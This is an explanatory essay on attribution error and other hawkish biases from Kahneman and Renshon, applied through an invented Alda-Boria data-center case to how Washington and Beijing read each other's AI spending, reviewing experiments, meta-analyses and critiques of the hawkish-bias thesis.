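# Attribution bias and hawkish bias in how Washington and Beijing read each other's AI investments

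## How can the same buildup look defensive from inside and aggressive from outside?

Attribution bias is a predictable error in how people explain one another's behavior. In international politics, it usually means attributing a rival's military buildup to ambition and one's own to the dangers one faces. Kahneman and Renshon (2009), in *Hawkish Biases*, include this error among what they call hawkish biases, which are errors of judgment that push people in a conflict toward suspicion, hostility and refusal to concede. They noticed that nearly all the errors of judgment psychologists had recently documented have this effect. When a leader listens to hawks, who favor pressure and distrust the rival's offers, and doves, who favor concession and reassurance, these biases make the hawks more persuasive than their arguments deserve.

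The United States and China spend heavily on chips, data centers and AI models that can serve both companies and armed forces, so officials in each capital have to judge what the other country's spending is for.

A simplified, invented case shows how each side could misread the other. Two states of about equal strength, Alda and Boria, build identical large data centers. Companies rent most of the computing power in both, and the armed forces use the rest. Each state's ministers tell their parliament that the other's plans left them no choice. Yet each cabinet thinks the other state built its data center because it wants to dominate its neighbor.

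### Character or circumstance

An *attribution* is an explanation of why someone acted as they did. A *dispositional* explanation cites the actor's character and aims, as in "Boria built because its leaders want to dominate the region." A *situational* explanation cites the pressures on the actor, as in "Boria built because Alda was building." Both can be partly true, but the balance between them matters for policy. Kahneman and Renshon point out that trying to restore trust may work if a rival is reacting to one's own aggressive behavior, but friendly gestures will probably achieve nothing if the rival's hostility is more deeply rooted.

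The classic evidence that people get the balance wrong comes from students reading essays about Fidel Castro. Jones and Harris (1967), in *The Attribution of Attitudes*, gave 51 students at Duke University a short essay on Castro's Cuba, supposedly another undergraduate's answer in a political science exam. Some essays defended Castro and others attacked him. Each student also saw the exam question. In the "choice" condition the question let the writer take either side. In the "no choice" condition it told the writer which side to argue. The students then estimated the writer's true attitude on a scale from 10 (strongly against Castro) to 70 (strongly for him). Their average estimates were:

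| | Essay for Castro | Essay against Castro | Gap |
|---|---|---|---|
| Writer chose the side | 59.62 | 17.38 | 42.24 |
| Exam question dictated the side | 44.10 | 22.87 | 21.23 |

If the exam question dictates which side to argue, the side doesn't show what the writer believes, so the gap in the bottom row should be close to zero, but it was 21 points. The students made some allowance for the instruction, which halved the gap, but they allowed too little. Kahneman and Renshon, retelling the experiment, call the difference between the two conditions "minor", which the figures don't support. Jones and Harris concluded more carefully that people do take situational constraints into account, but perhaps give them less weight than a rational analysis would.

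Jones and Harris ran a second experiment, with 97 students, to check whether the first group had missed the instruction or doubted the story about the exam. This time the writer was a college debater whose team adviser had sometimes picked the side. Readers of the assigned pro-Castro speech understood the constraint, rating the debater's freedom at about 2 on a scale where 7 meant complete freedom. The gap was still about 35 points when the debater chose the side and 18 when the adviser did. Some readers had first written an assigned speech themselves, which might have taught them how little such a speech reveals, but this had no systematic effect on their estimates.

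The readers' inference can be reasonably defended, because someone who can write a fluent case for Castro on demand may have some sympathy with it, or at least know the arguments unusually well. To address this possibility, Jones and Harris ran a third experiment with tape-recorded speeches on racial segregation, in which the speaker worked from a list of ready-made arguments. Listeners still inferred the speaker's attitude from the side the speaker took, even when the experimenter had assigned it.

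In the first experiment, readers of the dictated pro-Castro essay disagreed with one another far more than other readers did (a variance of 148, against less than 18 in every other group). Some took the essay more or less at face value and others discounted it almost entirely, a split that the averages hide. So the error is a tendency in a population, and some members of any given cabinet may well not make it.

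People tend to give too much weight to disposition and too little to situation when explaining other people's behavior. In 1977 the psychologist Lee Ross gave this tendency its best-known name, the *fundamental attribution error*. Psychologists also call it correspondence bias, because the observer infers an attitude that corresponds to the act. *Possible Explanations*, a Carleton College course page, notes that psychologists have replicated the effect with the Jones and Harris design for over 30 years, mostly on American students. East Asian observers seem to draw on a broader range of explanations, according to *Perceiving a Competitor* (Abbe, 2026), a US Army War College monograph.

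Researchers still disagree about why this happens. On one account, the observer first infers an attitude from the act (this person defended Castro, so this person likes Castro), then adjusts too little for the pressure on the actor. On another, the observer overlooks the pressures behind the act because the act itself is more vivid. The second account fits the data centers fairly well, since Alda's satellites can photograph Boria's building but not the meeting at which frightened Borian ministers voted to pay for it.

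Thinking harder doesn't reliably help either. Kahneman and Renshon cite an experiment by Roderick Kramer in which people who spent several minutes imagining the motives and strategies of the other players in a computer game became more suspicious of them. They also cite work finding that people who dwell on such judgments grow more confident in them, even when the judgments are wrong.

How far any of this applies to governments is uncertain. Kahneman and Renshon acknowledge that their evidence comes from experiments that did not involve conflict. Unlike a student judging a writer from a 200-word essay, a foreign ministry has years of files on the other government and a great deal to lose by guessing wrong. Those differences might make the error smaller or larger.

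### Why a hostile image lasts

When observers dislike Boria, a generous act improves its reputation more slowly than a threatening one damages it. This would not happen if they overrated character equally for every act. Kahneman and Renshon draw on a 1974 study whose participants attributed the good acts of people they liked, and the bad acts of people they disliked, to stable character. They attributed acts that went against their expectations to passing circumstances.

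Suppose Boria now offers to cap the size of its data center. Aldan ministers who already distrust Boria conclude that it has run short of money or chips. If Boria had expanded the center instead, they would have concluded that it wanted to dominate. Neither choice improves their opinion of Boria. In Kahneman and Renshon's account, this is how the hawkish position seems justified whether or not the opponent yields.

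The Norwegian researcher Daniel Heradstveit looked for the pattern among people living through a real conflict. Between 1970 and 1976 he interviewed politicians, foreign ministry officials, academics, journalists and Palestinian leaders in Egypt, Israel, Jordan, Lebanon and Syria. Kahneman and Renshon report that his interviewees attributed their adversaries' hostile acts to disposition and disregarded the context, and that the effect reversed when an adversary did something positive.

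The interviews are richer than a laboratory task but much messier. Bauer (1982), a Montreal political scientist who reviewed Heradstveit's book, counted about 300 interviewees and found the sample lopsided, with no religious or military leaders. Only three people represented Syria, all interviewed in 1970, and one was the director of the Norwegian consulate. The number of Arab interviewees fell from 55 in the first round to 29 in the last, while the number of Israelis rose from 34 to 77.

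Bauer also complained, more fundamentally, that Heradstveit treated the conflict as an ordinary quarrel between hostile countries when Israel's existence was at stake. If Bauer was right, an Israeli who explained hostile acts by hostile aims may have been describing the adversary correctly. Heradstveit's interviews can reveal a pattern in people's explanations but cannot establish which explanations were wrong.

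Later research in the region found exceptions to the pattern. Heradstveit and Bonham (1996), in *Attribution Theory and Arab Images of the Gulf War*, interviewed Arab elites after the 1991 Gulf War. The elites' explanations fitted the theory overall, but Egyptians' explanations of Iraq's behavior did not fully fit it, and neither did Moroccans' and Tunisians' explanations of the behavior of the coalition that fought Iraq. Heradstveit and Bonham suggest that a theory built on simple social situations may not transfer neatly to complex political ones.

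Horowitz (1987) used a far larger sample in *Israeli, Palestinian and Egyptian Explanations of Political Actions in the Middle East*. In 1982, 1,336 Israeli Jews, Palestinians living in Israel, and Egyptians explained three events. Two were violent, an Israeli air raid on Beirut and a Palestinian attack on a bus, and people in all three groups thought about them in parallel ways. The groups' interpretations diverged on the third, a peace treaty between Israel and Egypt, which appeared to unsettle the stereotyped expectations that each had of the others. This fits poorly with the idea that people always explain away a rival's good acts. They may find a peace treaty much harder to explain away than a modest gesture such as Boria's cap.

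Whether people think character can change also seems to matter. In two studies, Levontin, Halperin and Dweck (2013, *Implicit theories block negative attributions about a longstanding adversary*) led Israelis to believe that traits are malleable. This kept negative attitudes toward Arabs low and willingness to compromise high, even among participants steered toward dispositional explanations. An Aldan minister who blamed Boria's character for the data center could apparently still negotiate if the minister thought that character might improve.

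### How people explain their own acts

Alda's ministers, by contrast, explain their own data center by the pressure on them. Psychologists call this pattern the *actor-observer asymmetry*, in which people attribute their own behavior to their situation and other people's behavior to disposition. Edward Jones, who worked on the Castro experiment, and Richard Nisbett proposed it in 1971, and textbooks long treated it as settled.

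The actor-observer asymmetry turned out to be much weaker than its reputation suggested. In 2006 the psychologist Bertram Malle published a meta-analysis that pooled the results of 173 studies. He measured the asymmetry with *d*, the difference between two averages divided by the spread of the individual scores. By convention, 0.2 is a small effect and 0.8 a large one. Malle's average fell between −0.016 and 0.095, depending on how he scored the explanations. Even at 0.095, two bell curves would overlap by about 96 percent. Correcting for the likelihood that journals had favored positive results brought the average to zero.

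Malle's average was zero because two opposite effects canceled out. The asymmetry held for negative events, with people blaming circumstances for their own bad acts and character for other people's. It reversed for positive events, with people crediting themselves for their own good acts and circumstances for other people's. This looks like self-flattery more than any general difference between actors and observers. Self-flattery is common. Mezulis, Abramson and colleagues (2004) pooled 266 studies of how people explain events in their own lives and found that people attributed good events to internal and lasting causes much more than bad ones, with an average *d* of 0.96.

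None of this contradicts the Castro experiment. Jones and Harris compared observers' judgments with what a rational reader would infer, whereas Malle compared observers with actors. Observers can overrate the role of character even if actors overrate the role of their own character just as much. The meta-analysis does rule out the sweeping claim that governments will explain everything they do by their situation and everything a rival does by its nature.

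The narrower version predicts that the explanation will depend on how Alda's ministers see their data center. If they see it as a regrettable military necessity, they will blame Boria for it. If they see it as a national triumph, they will credit Aldan talent, and they may well attribute Boria's equal triumph to theft or subsidies. The same minister can give both explanations in the same week, depending on whether the audience asks about security or science. In either speech the minister may be saying what is useful, so public statements are weak evidence of what officials privately believe about their own motives.

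Some of the difference between the two cabinets' views comes from unequal information rather than bias. Alda's ministers know why they built because they took part in the decision, but they have to guess at Boria's reasons.

### The dilemma that needs no bias

Two states can end up in an arms race without anyone making a psychological mistake. In 1950, the political theorist John Herz named this problem the *security dilemma*. What one state does to feel safer makes another feel less safe, so both may arm without wanting conflict. The historian Herbert Butterfield, who described the same problem at about the same time, stressed that a government feels its own fear vividly but cannot feel the other side's fear of it. The government knows that it means no harm but forgets that the other side cannot know this.

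This can happen without bias, as an example with made-up numbers shows. Alda's cabinet thinks there is a 10 percent chance that Boria is *greedy*, meaning that it would want gains even if it were safe. Otherwise Boria is *security-seeking* and arms only to be safe. Alda would lose 100 units if it fell behind a greedy Boria. A data center costs 5 units after subtracting the rent that companies pay. The expected loss from not building is 0.1 × 100 = 10 units, which is more than the data center costs, so Alda builds even though its cabinet thinks Boria is probably security-seeking. Boria's cabinet makes the same calculation about Alda and builds too. Both states have spent 5 units on security, and the balance between them is unchanged.

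A security-seeking Boria would have built the data center just as a greedy one would, so the building is poor evidence of which kind of state Boria is. Alda's estimate of the chance that Boria is greedy should therefore stay near 10 percent. But if Alda's ministers make the attribution error, underrating the pressure on Boria, and raise the estimate to 40 percent, the expected loss from falling behind rises from 10 units to 40. Projects costing 20 or 30 units, which would have looked wasteful a year earlier, then start to look prudent.

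The political scientist Robert Jervis, whose *Perception and Misperception in International Politics* appeared in 1976, called the result a spiral. With the data centers it would run roughly like this:

1. Alda builds out of fear. Its ministers know this about themselves and assume that it is obvious to Boria as well (psychologists call this overestimate the illusion of transparency).
2. It is not obvious to Boria, whose ministers take the center as a sign of Aldan ambition and order a second one of their own.
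3. Alda's ministers look for the cause of the second center. They rule out their own building, since they meant no harm by it. That leaves Boria's character.
4. Alda orders a second center, larger than Boria's. Borian ministers now explain *that* by Alda's character.
5. One side, worried about the cost, proposes a limit. The other takes the proposal as a sign of weakness and keeps building.

The dilemma alone explains only the opening moves. The bias enters at steps 2, 3 and 5, where each cabinet infers too much from the rival's buildup and too little from its restraint. The mistake at step 3 is neglecting the effects of one's own hostility, which Kahneman and Renshon list among the main consequences of the attribution error. Without the bias, Alda and Boria would still have a data center each, because neither can observe the other's cabinet discussions, but they would have less reason to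 build the later ones.

Jervis added in 1978 that the dilemma is milder when outsiders can tell defensive weapons from offensive ones. A coastal fort is fairly reassuring because it cannot move to attack another country. A data center that serves both companies and the armed forces is close to the worst case. Boria's building looks the same from outside whether people use it to run payroll software or to plan an invasion, so Alda's ministers have to rely on what they already believe about Boria.

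The situational reading is not a safe default, because a greedy state also says that it is only responding to threats, and a rival that believes this may fail to arm in time. Kahneman and Renshon note that many European politicians in the 1930s excused Hitler's actions as a reaction to Germany's position after the Treaty of Versailles, when a dispositional explanation would have served them better.

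### The mirror image

During the Cold War, the American social psychologist Urie Bronfenbrenner observed something much like the case of Alda and Boria. He spoke conversational Russian, and on a visit to the Soviet Union he talked to people about the United States. In a 1961 article quoted by Abbe, he wrote that "the Russian's distorted picture of us was curiously similar to our view of them". He called this a mirror image, because people in each country saw the other as the aggressor and believed its government deceived its own people and could not be trusted. Bronfenbrenner warned that such images could become self-fulfilling, since each side would treat the other as an enemy and be treated as one in return.

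His evidence was one traveler's conversations in a country where people had reason to be careful with foreigners. Matching accusations also need not be equally false. If Alda and Boria each call the other an aggressor, both could be wrong, or one could be right.

Abbe sees the same pattern between the United States and China. Each describes the other's actions as expansionist, escalatory and revisionist (seeking to overturn the existing order). The US secretary of war calls China the "pacing threat", and the Chinese government calls the United States the "strong enemy". But in Abbe's reading of the research, Chinese observers view the United States more negatively than Americans view China, although American distrust may be rising toward the Chinese level.

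## Which biases are said to favor hawkish advice, and how does each work?

The attribution error is one of seven biases on Kahneman and Renshon's list. They first made their case in *Why Hawks Win*, a 2007 article in *Foreign Policy* magazine, where they claimed that every bias they had listed from 40 years of psychological research favored hawks. They did not conclude that hawks are necessarily wrong.

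Kahneman and Renshon were more guarded in the 2009 chapter. They changed "all the biases" to almost all of them, and claimed that biased leaders will make hawkish decisions more often than unbiased ones would. They count something as a bias if errors in one direction are more likely than errors in the other. Where nobody knows the right answer, they use the opinion of a knowledgeable but uninvolved observer as the standard. They restated the claim in nearly the same words in 2017.

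Kahneman and Renshon acknowledged that nobody can prove a bias caused a particular decision, so they offered the biases as hypotheses for historians to check against evidence of what leaders believed, wanted and feared at the time. They noticed the hawkish pattern by chance, found no deep reason for it and did not claim that it always holds. Renshon told Harvard Magazine, in *Willing to War*, that biases are not the main explanation for why leaders go to war or make peace.

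Kahneman and Renshon compare studying the list of biases to the training of a histologist, who learns to recognize a type of cancer cell by studying many slides, even though no two cells look alike. The comparison is a little generous, because a histologist can eventually find out whether a diagnosis was right, while a historian who has learned to look for hawkish bias may find it everywhere and never be corrected.

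### Overconfidence and the illusion of transparency

*Positive illusions* are people's inflated views of their own abilities, their control over events and their prospects. In one survey that Kahneman and Renshon cite, 94 percent of university professors rated themselves better teachers than the average at their institution. In 2006 the political scientist Dominic Johnson and colleagues had adults from around Cambridge, Massachusetts, run fictional countries in a six-round war game. Players generally overrated themselves, especially those who attacked without provocation, although that link was statistically significant only for men. If two rival countries each put their chance of winning a war against the other at 70 percent, at least one of them is wrong, and they may fight when accurate estimates would have led them to bargain.

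The *illusion of transparency* leads Alda's ministers to assume that their peaceful intentions are obvious. Unlike the attribution error, which affects how a government sees its rival, this bias affects how a government thinks its rival sees it. Kahneman and Renshon cite experiments in which players in a truth-telling game thought their lies were more obvious than they were, and witnesses to a staged emergency wrongly believed that their concern showed. Negotiators overestimated how well the other side understood their preferences, even when they had reason to keep them secret.

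A government that means no harm, and thinks its rival already knows this, will do too little to reassure it. This helps hawks indirectly, because a dove who proposes a reassuring gesture has to argue that it is worth making to a leader who considers it a waste.

Kahneman and Renshon give an example from October 1950, during the Korean War. US-led United Nations forces were advancing rapidly up the Korean peninsula, and Washington was debating how far to go toward the Yalu River, on the Chinese border. China had warned that it would intervene if any forces other than South Korea's crossed the 38th parallel, the line between the two Koreas. American leaders did not intend to invade China and, on Kahneman and Renshon's reading, assumed that the Chinese knew this. When China intervened with almost 800,000 troops, the Americans had ruled out their own advance as a cause, so they attributed the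 intervention to fundamental Chinese hostility toward the United States. Some historians now think that China's leaders may have seen the advance as a threat to their regime.

The evidence for what Washington assumed is weaker than the story suggests, because it rests largely on a sentence from the memoirs of Dean Acheson, the secretary of state at the time. He wrote that "no possible shred of evidence" could have existed in Chinese minds about the UN forces' "non-threatening intentions". Read literally, this means that the Chinese had no sign of those peaceful intentions. Kahneman and Renshon take it to mean that the Chinese had no reason to doubt them, which is probably what Acheson meant. Even so, American leaders could have understood that China felt threatened and still thought its warning was a bluff. In that case, they would have misjudged China's resolve, and the illusion of transparency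 would have played no part.

### Why an equal cut feels unequal

Three more of the biases come from *prospect theory*, which Kahneman and the psychologist Amos Tversky published in 1979 to describe how people actually choose between risky options. Economists had usually assumed that people judge a choice by the total wealth it would leave them with. Kahneman and Tversky proposed that people judge it by gains and losses, measured from a *reference point* that is usually what they have now. In a later version of the theory, the psychological value *v* of a gain or loss of size *x* is:

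$$v(x)=\begin{cases}x^{\alpha} & \text{for a gain } (x\ge 0)\\ -\lambda\,(-x)^{\alpha} & \text{for a loss } (x<0)\end{cases}$$

The exponent α is a little below 1 (Tversky and Kahneman estimated 0.88 in 1992), so the second hundred dollars matters slightly less than the first. The multiplier λ is the extra weight on losses, and *loss aversion* means that λ is greater than 1. The median estimate in 1992 was 2.25, which economists still use for comparison, as in *Noisy Certification in a Duopolistic Setting with Loss-Averse Buyers* (2025). At that value, losing $100 outweighs winning $200, which fits Kahneman and Renshon's report that most people refuse a coin flip on those terms.

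In the standard demonstration, Kahneman, Jack Knetsch and Richard Thaler gave coffee mugs to half the people in a classroom, told them the mugs were theirs to keep, and asked for the lowest price at which they would sell. The other half could choose either a mug or money, and wrote down the sum they would find as good as the mug. Everyone therefore faced the same two outcomes, going home with a mug or with cash. Yet the owners valued the mug at $7.12 on average and the others at $3.50. Kahneman and Renshon explain that the owners thought of giving up a mug, while the others thought of getting one. This tendency to value something more once you own it is called the *endowment effect*, and it appeared within minutes of the owners receiving their mugs.

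Now suppose that Alda and Boria negotiate a mutual cut of 10 units of military computing power, and that a unit cut by the rival adds as much to a state's security as a unit of its own. The deal leaves the balance between them exactly where it was. If λ is 2.25, and α is set to 1 to keep the sum simple, each cabinet feels:

10 (the rival's cut) − 2.25 × 10 (its own cut) = −12.5

Both cabinets feel cheated by an equal exchange, and no other ratio would satisfy both. Alda would want Boria to cut at least 22.5 units in return for Alda's 10, and Boria would want Alda to cut at least 22.5 in return for Boria's 10. A deal is still possible if it also brings each side something else, such as money saved, that feels worth more than 12.5 units.

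Kahneman and Renshon call this *concession aversion*, and think two other things make it worse. Leaders anticipate how much they would regret a bad deal, and the worst regret comes from having trusted an opponent who then cheats. People also seem to get used to gains faster than to losses. If Boria seizes a province from Alda, Borians may soon see it as their own while Aldans still see it as theirs, so both would experience giving it up as a loss.

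People do not show the endowment effect for goods they hold only to trade, and the economist John List found that experienced traders of sports memorabilia were less likely to show it even for other collectibles. A government that built computing capacity as a bargaining chip might therefore give it up without much pain, though it would have good reason to pretend that the concession hurt.

How well has loss aversion held up? Brown, Imai and colleagues (2024), in *Meta-analysis of Empirical Estimates of Loss Aversion*, pooled 607 estimates from 150 articles and arrived at an average λ of 1.955, with a 95 percent probability that the true value lies between 1.820 and 2.102. Other researchers have found much less. *Mimicry without understanding* (2026), a paper on decision biases in language models, sets that result beside two others. Walasek, Mullett and Stewart estimated λ at 1.31 from 17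 studies. Yechiam and Zeif reanalyzed the data that Brown and colleagues had collected, keeping to gambles with equal-sized gains and losses in no particular order, and got 1.07, which was not significantly different from no loss aversion at all. The choice of estimate makes a large difference to the negotiation over computing power:

| Estimate | λ | How a 10-for-10 cut feels to each side |
|---|---|---|
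| Tversky and Kahneman, 1992 | 2.25 | −12.5 |
| Brown and colleagues | 1.955 | −9.6 |
| Walasek, Mullett and Stewart | 1.31 | −3.1 |
| Yechiam and Zeif | 1.07 | −0.7 |

With the lowest estimate, a modest saving in money would be enough to rescue the deal.

The disagreement may reflect more than noise. In *How to Make Loss Aversion Disappear and Reverse*, Walasek and Stewart (2014) ran four experiments that varied the range of gains and losses participants saw while choosing. Depending on the range, people showed loss aversion, no loss aversion or the reverse. Walasek and Stewart suggest that people judge a loss by comparing it with other losses they have seen. If they are right, λ is not fixed, and how painful a 10-unit cut feels to Alda's cabinet will depend partly on what other cuts it has been discussing.

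### Gambling to avoid a sure loss

In *Why Hawks Win*, Kahneman and Renshon describe a choice between losing $890 for certain and taking a gamble with a 90 percent chance of losing $1,000 and a 10 percent chance of losing nothing. A large majority of people take the gamble, even though it loses $900 on average, $10 more than the certain loss.

Loss aversion does not explain this, because both options are losses and λ multiplies them equally. The exponent α is one cause, but a small one. It makes the step from losing $890 to losing $1,000 feel smaller than it is. With α at 0.88, the two options have nearly equal values before multiplying by λ, 394 for the sure loss and 393 for the gamble.

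The other cause is the *certainty effect*, people's tendency to give outcomes that are certain more weight than those that are merely likely. Kahneman and Tversky illustrated it with Russian roulette. Most people would pay more to remove the only bullet from the gun than to reduce the number of bullets from four to three, although the chance of dying falls by the same amount. In the choice between losses, a 90 percent chance of losing $1,000 counts for less than 90 percent as much as a certain loss of $1,000. If people weight it as though it were 80 percent, the gamble's value drops from 393 to 349, which makes it clearly the less painful option. Kahneman and Renshon think the certainty effect is probably the more important cause.

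The losing side in a war has much the same choice. Surrender is a sure loss, while fighting on risks a worse one but leaves a slim chance of avoiding loss altogether. Renshon saw the American debate over Iraq in 2007 this way: withdrawing meant admitting defeat, while sending more troops kept some kind of victory possible. The bias prolongs wars more obviously than it starts them, but it could also matter in peacetime, because leaders judge whether they are losing against a reference point. If Alda once led Boria by ten years in computing and now leads by two, Alda's ministers may feel that they are losing and take more risks, even though they are still ahead.

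Kahneman and Renshon acknowledge that this bias is hard to distinguish from self-interest. A leader who will fall from power after a defeat has little more to lose by fighting on, whatever happens to everyone else, so the gamble may be rational for that leader.

The laboratory result has replicated in part. In 2025, *Revisiting mental accounting classic paradigms* repeated one of Tversky and Kahneman's problems and found that 84 percent of people avoided risk when choosing between gains, but only 56 percent did when choosing between losses. People were more willing to gamble when facing a loss, as prospect theory predicts, but most still took the sure loss.

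### Planning for a war that may not come

*Pseudo-certainty* is the mistake of treating an outcome as certain when it is certain only if an earlier, uncertain stage of the decision goes a particular way. Tversky and Kahneman showed this with two mathematically equivalent problems.

In one problem, participants imagined a two-stage game. They had a 75 percent chance of leaving with nothing and a 25 percent chance of reaching the second stage, where they could take either a sure $30 or an 80 percent chance of $45. They had to choose before the game began, and 74 percent chose the sure $30. In the other problem, participants chose between a 25 percent chance of $30 and a 20 percent chance of $45. These are the same two options, because 80 percent of 25 percent is 20 percent, but 58 percent preferred the $45. In the two-stage version, people had apparently ignored the first stage and accepted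 a lower expected payoff for a certainty they did not have.

Kahneman and Renshon apply this to Israel's decision about the Sinai Peninsula, which it had captured in 1967. If another war with Egypt broke out, the Sinai would keep Egyptian forces away from Israel's borders, and Israeli hawks nearly succeeded in preventing its return. Their argument started from the second stage, a war already under way, in which the Sinai was certainly an advantage. But returning the Sinai could also make war less likely in the first place. The risk that matters is a product of two numbers:

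P(war and defeat) = P(war) × P(defeat if war comes)

A leader influenced by pseudo-certainty considers only how the country would fare in a war, not how likely the war is. Israel agreed to return the Sinai in the Camp David Accords of 1978, and Kahneman and Renshon think the decades of peace since then strongly suggest that the hawks who opposed the return were wrong.

An invented case about chips shows how the mistake could work. Alda forbids its companies to sell advanced chips to Boria, and Boria offers a broader settlement if Alda lifts the ban. Alda's analysts make these estimates:

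| | Keep the ban | Lift the ban |
|---|---|---|
| Chance of war | 10% | 8% |
| Chance of defeat if war comes | 40% | 45% |
| Chance of war and defeat | 4.0% | 3.6% |

The hawk tells the cabinet that if war comes, those chips will make defeat more likely, and they would, by five percentage points. The dove replies that war will probably not come and that lifting the ban makes it even less likely. On these numbers lifting the ban is safer, although the hawk's warning sounds more persuasive.

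Small changes in the numbers would reverse the answer. If lifting the ban reduced the chance of war only to 9 percent, the overall risk would be 4.05 percent and the hawk would be barely right. If lifting the ban emboldened Boria and raised the chance of war to 12 percent, the overall risk would be 5.4 percent. The cabinet also has an innocent reason to concentrate on the second row. Alda's generals can estimate it from what the chips do for weapons, but the first row depends on Boria's intentions, which nobody in the room knows.

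The Sinai case is also an imperfect match for the experiment. Participants who chose the $30 were sure to get it if they reached the second stage, whereas holding the Sinai would only have improved Israel's odds in a war. And a long peace after the concession doesn't prove that it was the better bet in 1978, since a poor bet can still turn out well.

### Discounting an offer because of who made it

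*Reactive devaluation* means valuing a proposal less because the adversary made it. Maoz, Ward and colleagues (2002) tested this in *Reactive Devaluation Of An "Israeli" Vs. "Palestinian" Peace Proposal*. They showed Israeli Jews a peace plan that the Israeli government had written. Participants who believed it came from the Palestinians liked it less than those who believed it came from their own government. In a second study, Israeli Jews and Israeli Arabs both rated a Palestinian plan lower when the researchers attributed it to the "other side".

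The researchers also attributed a proposal to Israel's government, which was dovish at the time. Arabs and Jewish hawks each thought the proposal was relatively bad for their own people and good for their adversaries, but Jewish doves did not. So people discount proposals from opponents within their own country as well as from other countries, and hawks may discount their own government's proposals when doves are in charge.

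People can value the same peace plan differently depending on who they think wrote it. In a third study, Maoz and colleagues examined whether this happens because the supposed author changes how people interpret the terms. Many phrases in peace plans can be read in more than one way. If Boria proposes "reasonable inspections" of data centers, an Aldan minister may imagine Borian spies in the server rooms, but picture a polite annual visit when the same phrase appears in an Aldan draft.

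People's opinion of a proposal can depend on how the adversary responds to it, as well as on who wrote it. In a later experiment, reported in *The Effect of News Coverage Concerning the Opponent's Reaction to a Concession*, Israeli Jews read a news report about a concession that Israel had proposed. Their opinion of the concession depended on whether they read that the opponent had accepted or rejected it.

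The participants may still have been rational. An adversary usually writes proposals that suit itself, so knowing the author is useful, especially to someone who can't work out what every clause would mean in practice. Kahneman and Renshon accept that leaders have a duty to be wary of such offers, but think they will be warier than an unbiased observer would be. The experiments can't establish this because they include no measure of how much wariness was justified.

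### Does the list really lean one way?

*Foreign Policy* followed the 2007 article with an online debate between two journalists, Matthew Continetti of the conservative *Weekly Standard* and Matthew Yglesias of the liberal *American Prospect*. According to Opinio Juris' *Why Hawks (Almost Always) Win*, Continetti objected that doves show these biases as often as hawks do, since doves take an adversary's docility at face value just as hawks take its hostility.

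Kahneman and Renshon's evidence partly supports Continetti. The 1974 study they cite also found the same pattern for people participants liked. An Aldan minister who trusts Boria would therefore excuse its threats, just as one who distrusts Boria discounts its offers. The bias strengthens whatever opinion the minister already holds. It favors hawks on average only if distrust is the more common starting point, which is plausible between rivals. In their 2009 chapter, Kahneman and Renshon limit this part of their argument to cases where hostility and suspicion already exist.

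Yglesias defended the article by arguing that most decisions to go to war have been mistakes for at least one side. That may be so, but it leaves out the wars that a country wrongly avoided or entered too late. In Marginal Revolution's *Are we predisposed to be excessively hawkish?* (2007), the economist Tyler Cowen argued that some just wars go unfought because people care too little about foreign victims, as in Rwanda and Darfur, and that the United States entered World War II too late. If that is a bias, it favors inaction, and it is not on Kahneman and Renshon's list.

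Another economist, Bryan Caplan, thought the 2009 chapter a big improvement on the article but complained on Econlib that Kahneman and Renshon had never gone through the biases one at a time and asked whether each could also favor doves. It isn't hard to do:

| Bias | An argument it could strengthen for a hawk | An argument it could strengthen for a dove |
|---|---|---|
| Positive illusions | We would win quickly. | We can talk them into a settlement. |
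| Attribution error | Their threats show what they are really like. | Their friendly gestures show what they are really like. |
| Illusion of transparency | They know we are peaceful, so we needn't reassure them. | They know we would fight, so we needn't warn them. |
| Loss aversion | We would be giving up something that is ours. | A war would put everything we have at risk. |
| Risk seeking in losses | Fighting on is our last chance to avoid defeat. | A risky peace offer is our last chance to avoid defeat. |
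| Pseudo-certainty | If war comes, we will need those chips. | If they keep the agreement, we will be safe. |
| Reactive devaluation | It is their plan, so it must be bad for us. | It is our hawks' plan, so it must be reckless. |

Each bias could favor either the hawk or the dove. This is consistent with Kahneman and Renshon, who claim only that the hawkish versions are more common in conflicts, but it means that psychology alone cannot settle which adviser a bias will help. The effect of loss aversion depends largely on the reference point. It helps the hawk when the question is whether to give something up, but it should help the dove when a country at peace is considering an attack, since war endangers what the country already has. Kahneman and Renshon think optimism favors aggression once a conflict exists or a government is already considering hostile action, but they concede that its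 effect is less clear in a tense situation that could still lead to a settlement.

The list is incomplete, and a longer one might favor either hawkish or dovish advice. It leaves out *omission bias*, the tendency to judge harm caused by acting more harshly than equal harm caused by doing nothing, which should make leaders slower to start wars. Caplan noted that it also leaves out *social desirability bias*, people's preference for saying what sounds admirable. Including that bias would have strengthened the hawkish case, because standing up for one's country sounds better than swallowing one's pride to avoid a destructive fight.

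Hawkish and dovish advisers may also make different errors, so a leader's choice between them may affect which biases shape the advice. Adam Brown's political science dissertation, *Of Six Minds on the Matter* (2017), divides foreign policy decision makers into three hawkish and three dovish types and proposes that each type is prone to different biases.

The 1930s are the most awkward case for Kahneman and Renshon, who admit that the British doves were wrong about Hitler. American Heritage's *Optimism in War*, a historical critique of their 2007 article, argues that they treat this too lightly, given the tens of millions of deaths that followed. It says that British and French generals fatally underestimated their chances against Germany between 1936 and 1939, and that politicians were eager to believe them. It finds the same pessimism in George McClellan, the Union general in the American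 Civil War who kept overestimating the enemy's strength, and probably in the Austrian commander whom Prussia defeated in 1866. Kahneman and Renshon had written that optimistic generals can be found before every war, usually on both sides. These cases don't quite contradict that, but they show that pessimism can do as much harm as optimism.

Historians disagree about what kind of mistake appeasement was. A Hoover Institution essay draws on British cabinet minutes to argue that Prime Minister Neville Chamberlain and Foreign Secretary Lord Halifax recognized that Britain and France would win a war over Czechoslovakia, but gave way because they believed no responsible leader of a great nation could contemplate war. If this is right, their error was to trust wishfully that Hitler saw the world as they did.

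Other scholars doubt that bias played much of a role in appeasement. The political scientist Costantino Pischedda describes how researchers have recently argued that British decisions were strategically sound. Jeffrey Record, in a monograph for the US Army's Strategic Studies Institute, argues that British and French leaders had no simple or obvious choice, that hindsight has distorted later judgments of them, and that Hitler was a threat without equal. If appeasement was a reasonable policy that failed, it is a weak example of dovish bias. Kahneman and Renshon also knew the outcomes at the Yalu and in the Sinai, so the same caution applies to those examples.

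Popular memory of the 1930s may make people more hawkish. The American Conservative's *Ack!*, a commentary on the 2007 article, suggests that people listen to hawks partly because they grew up with stories in which every enemy is another Hitler and every compromise another Munich. If so, some of the hawks' advantage comes from culture, and it might be weaker in a country where children grow up with different stories.

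### Can a bias be useful?

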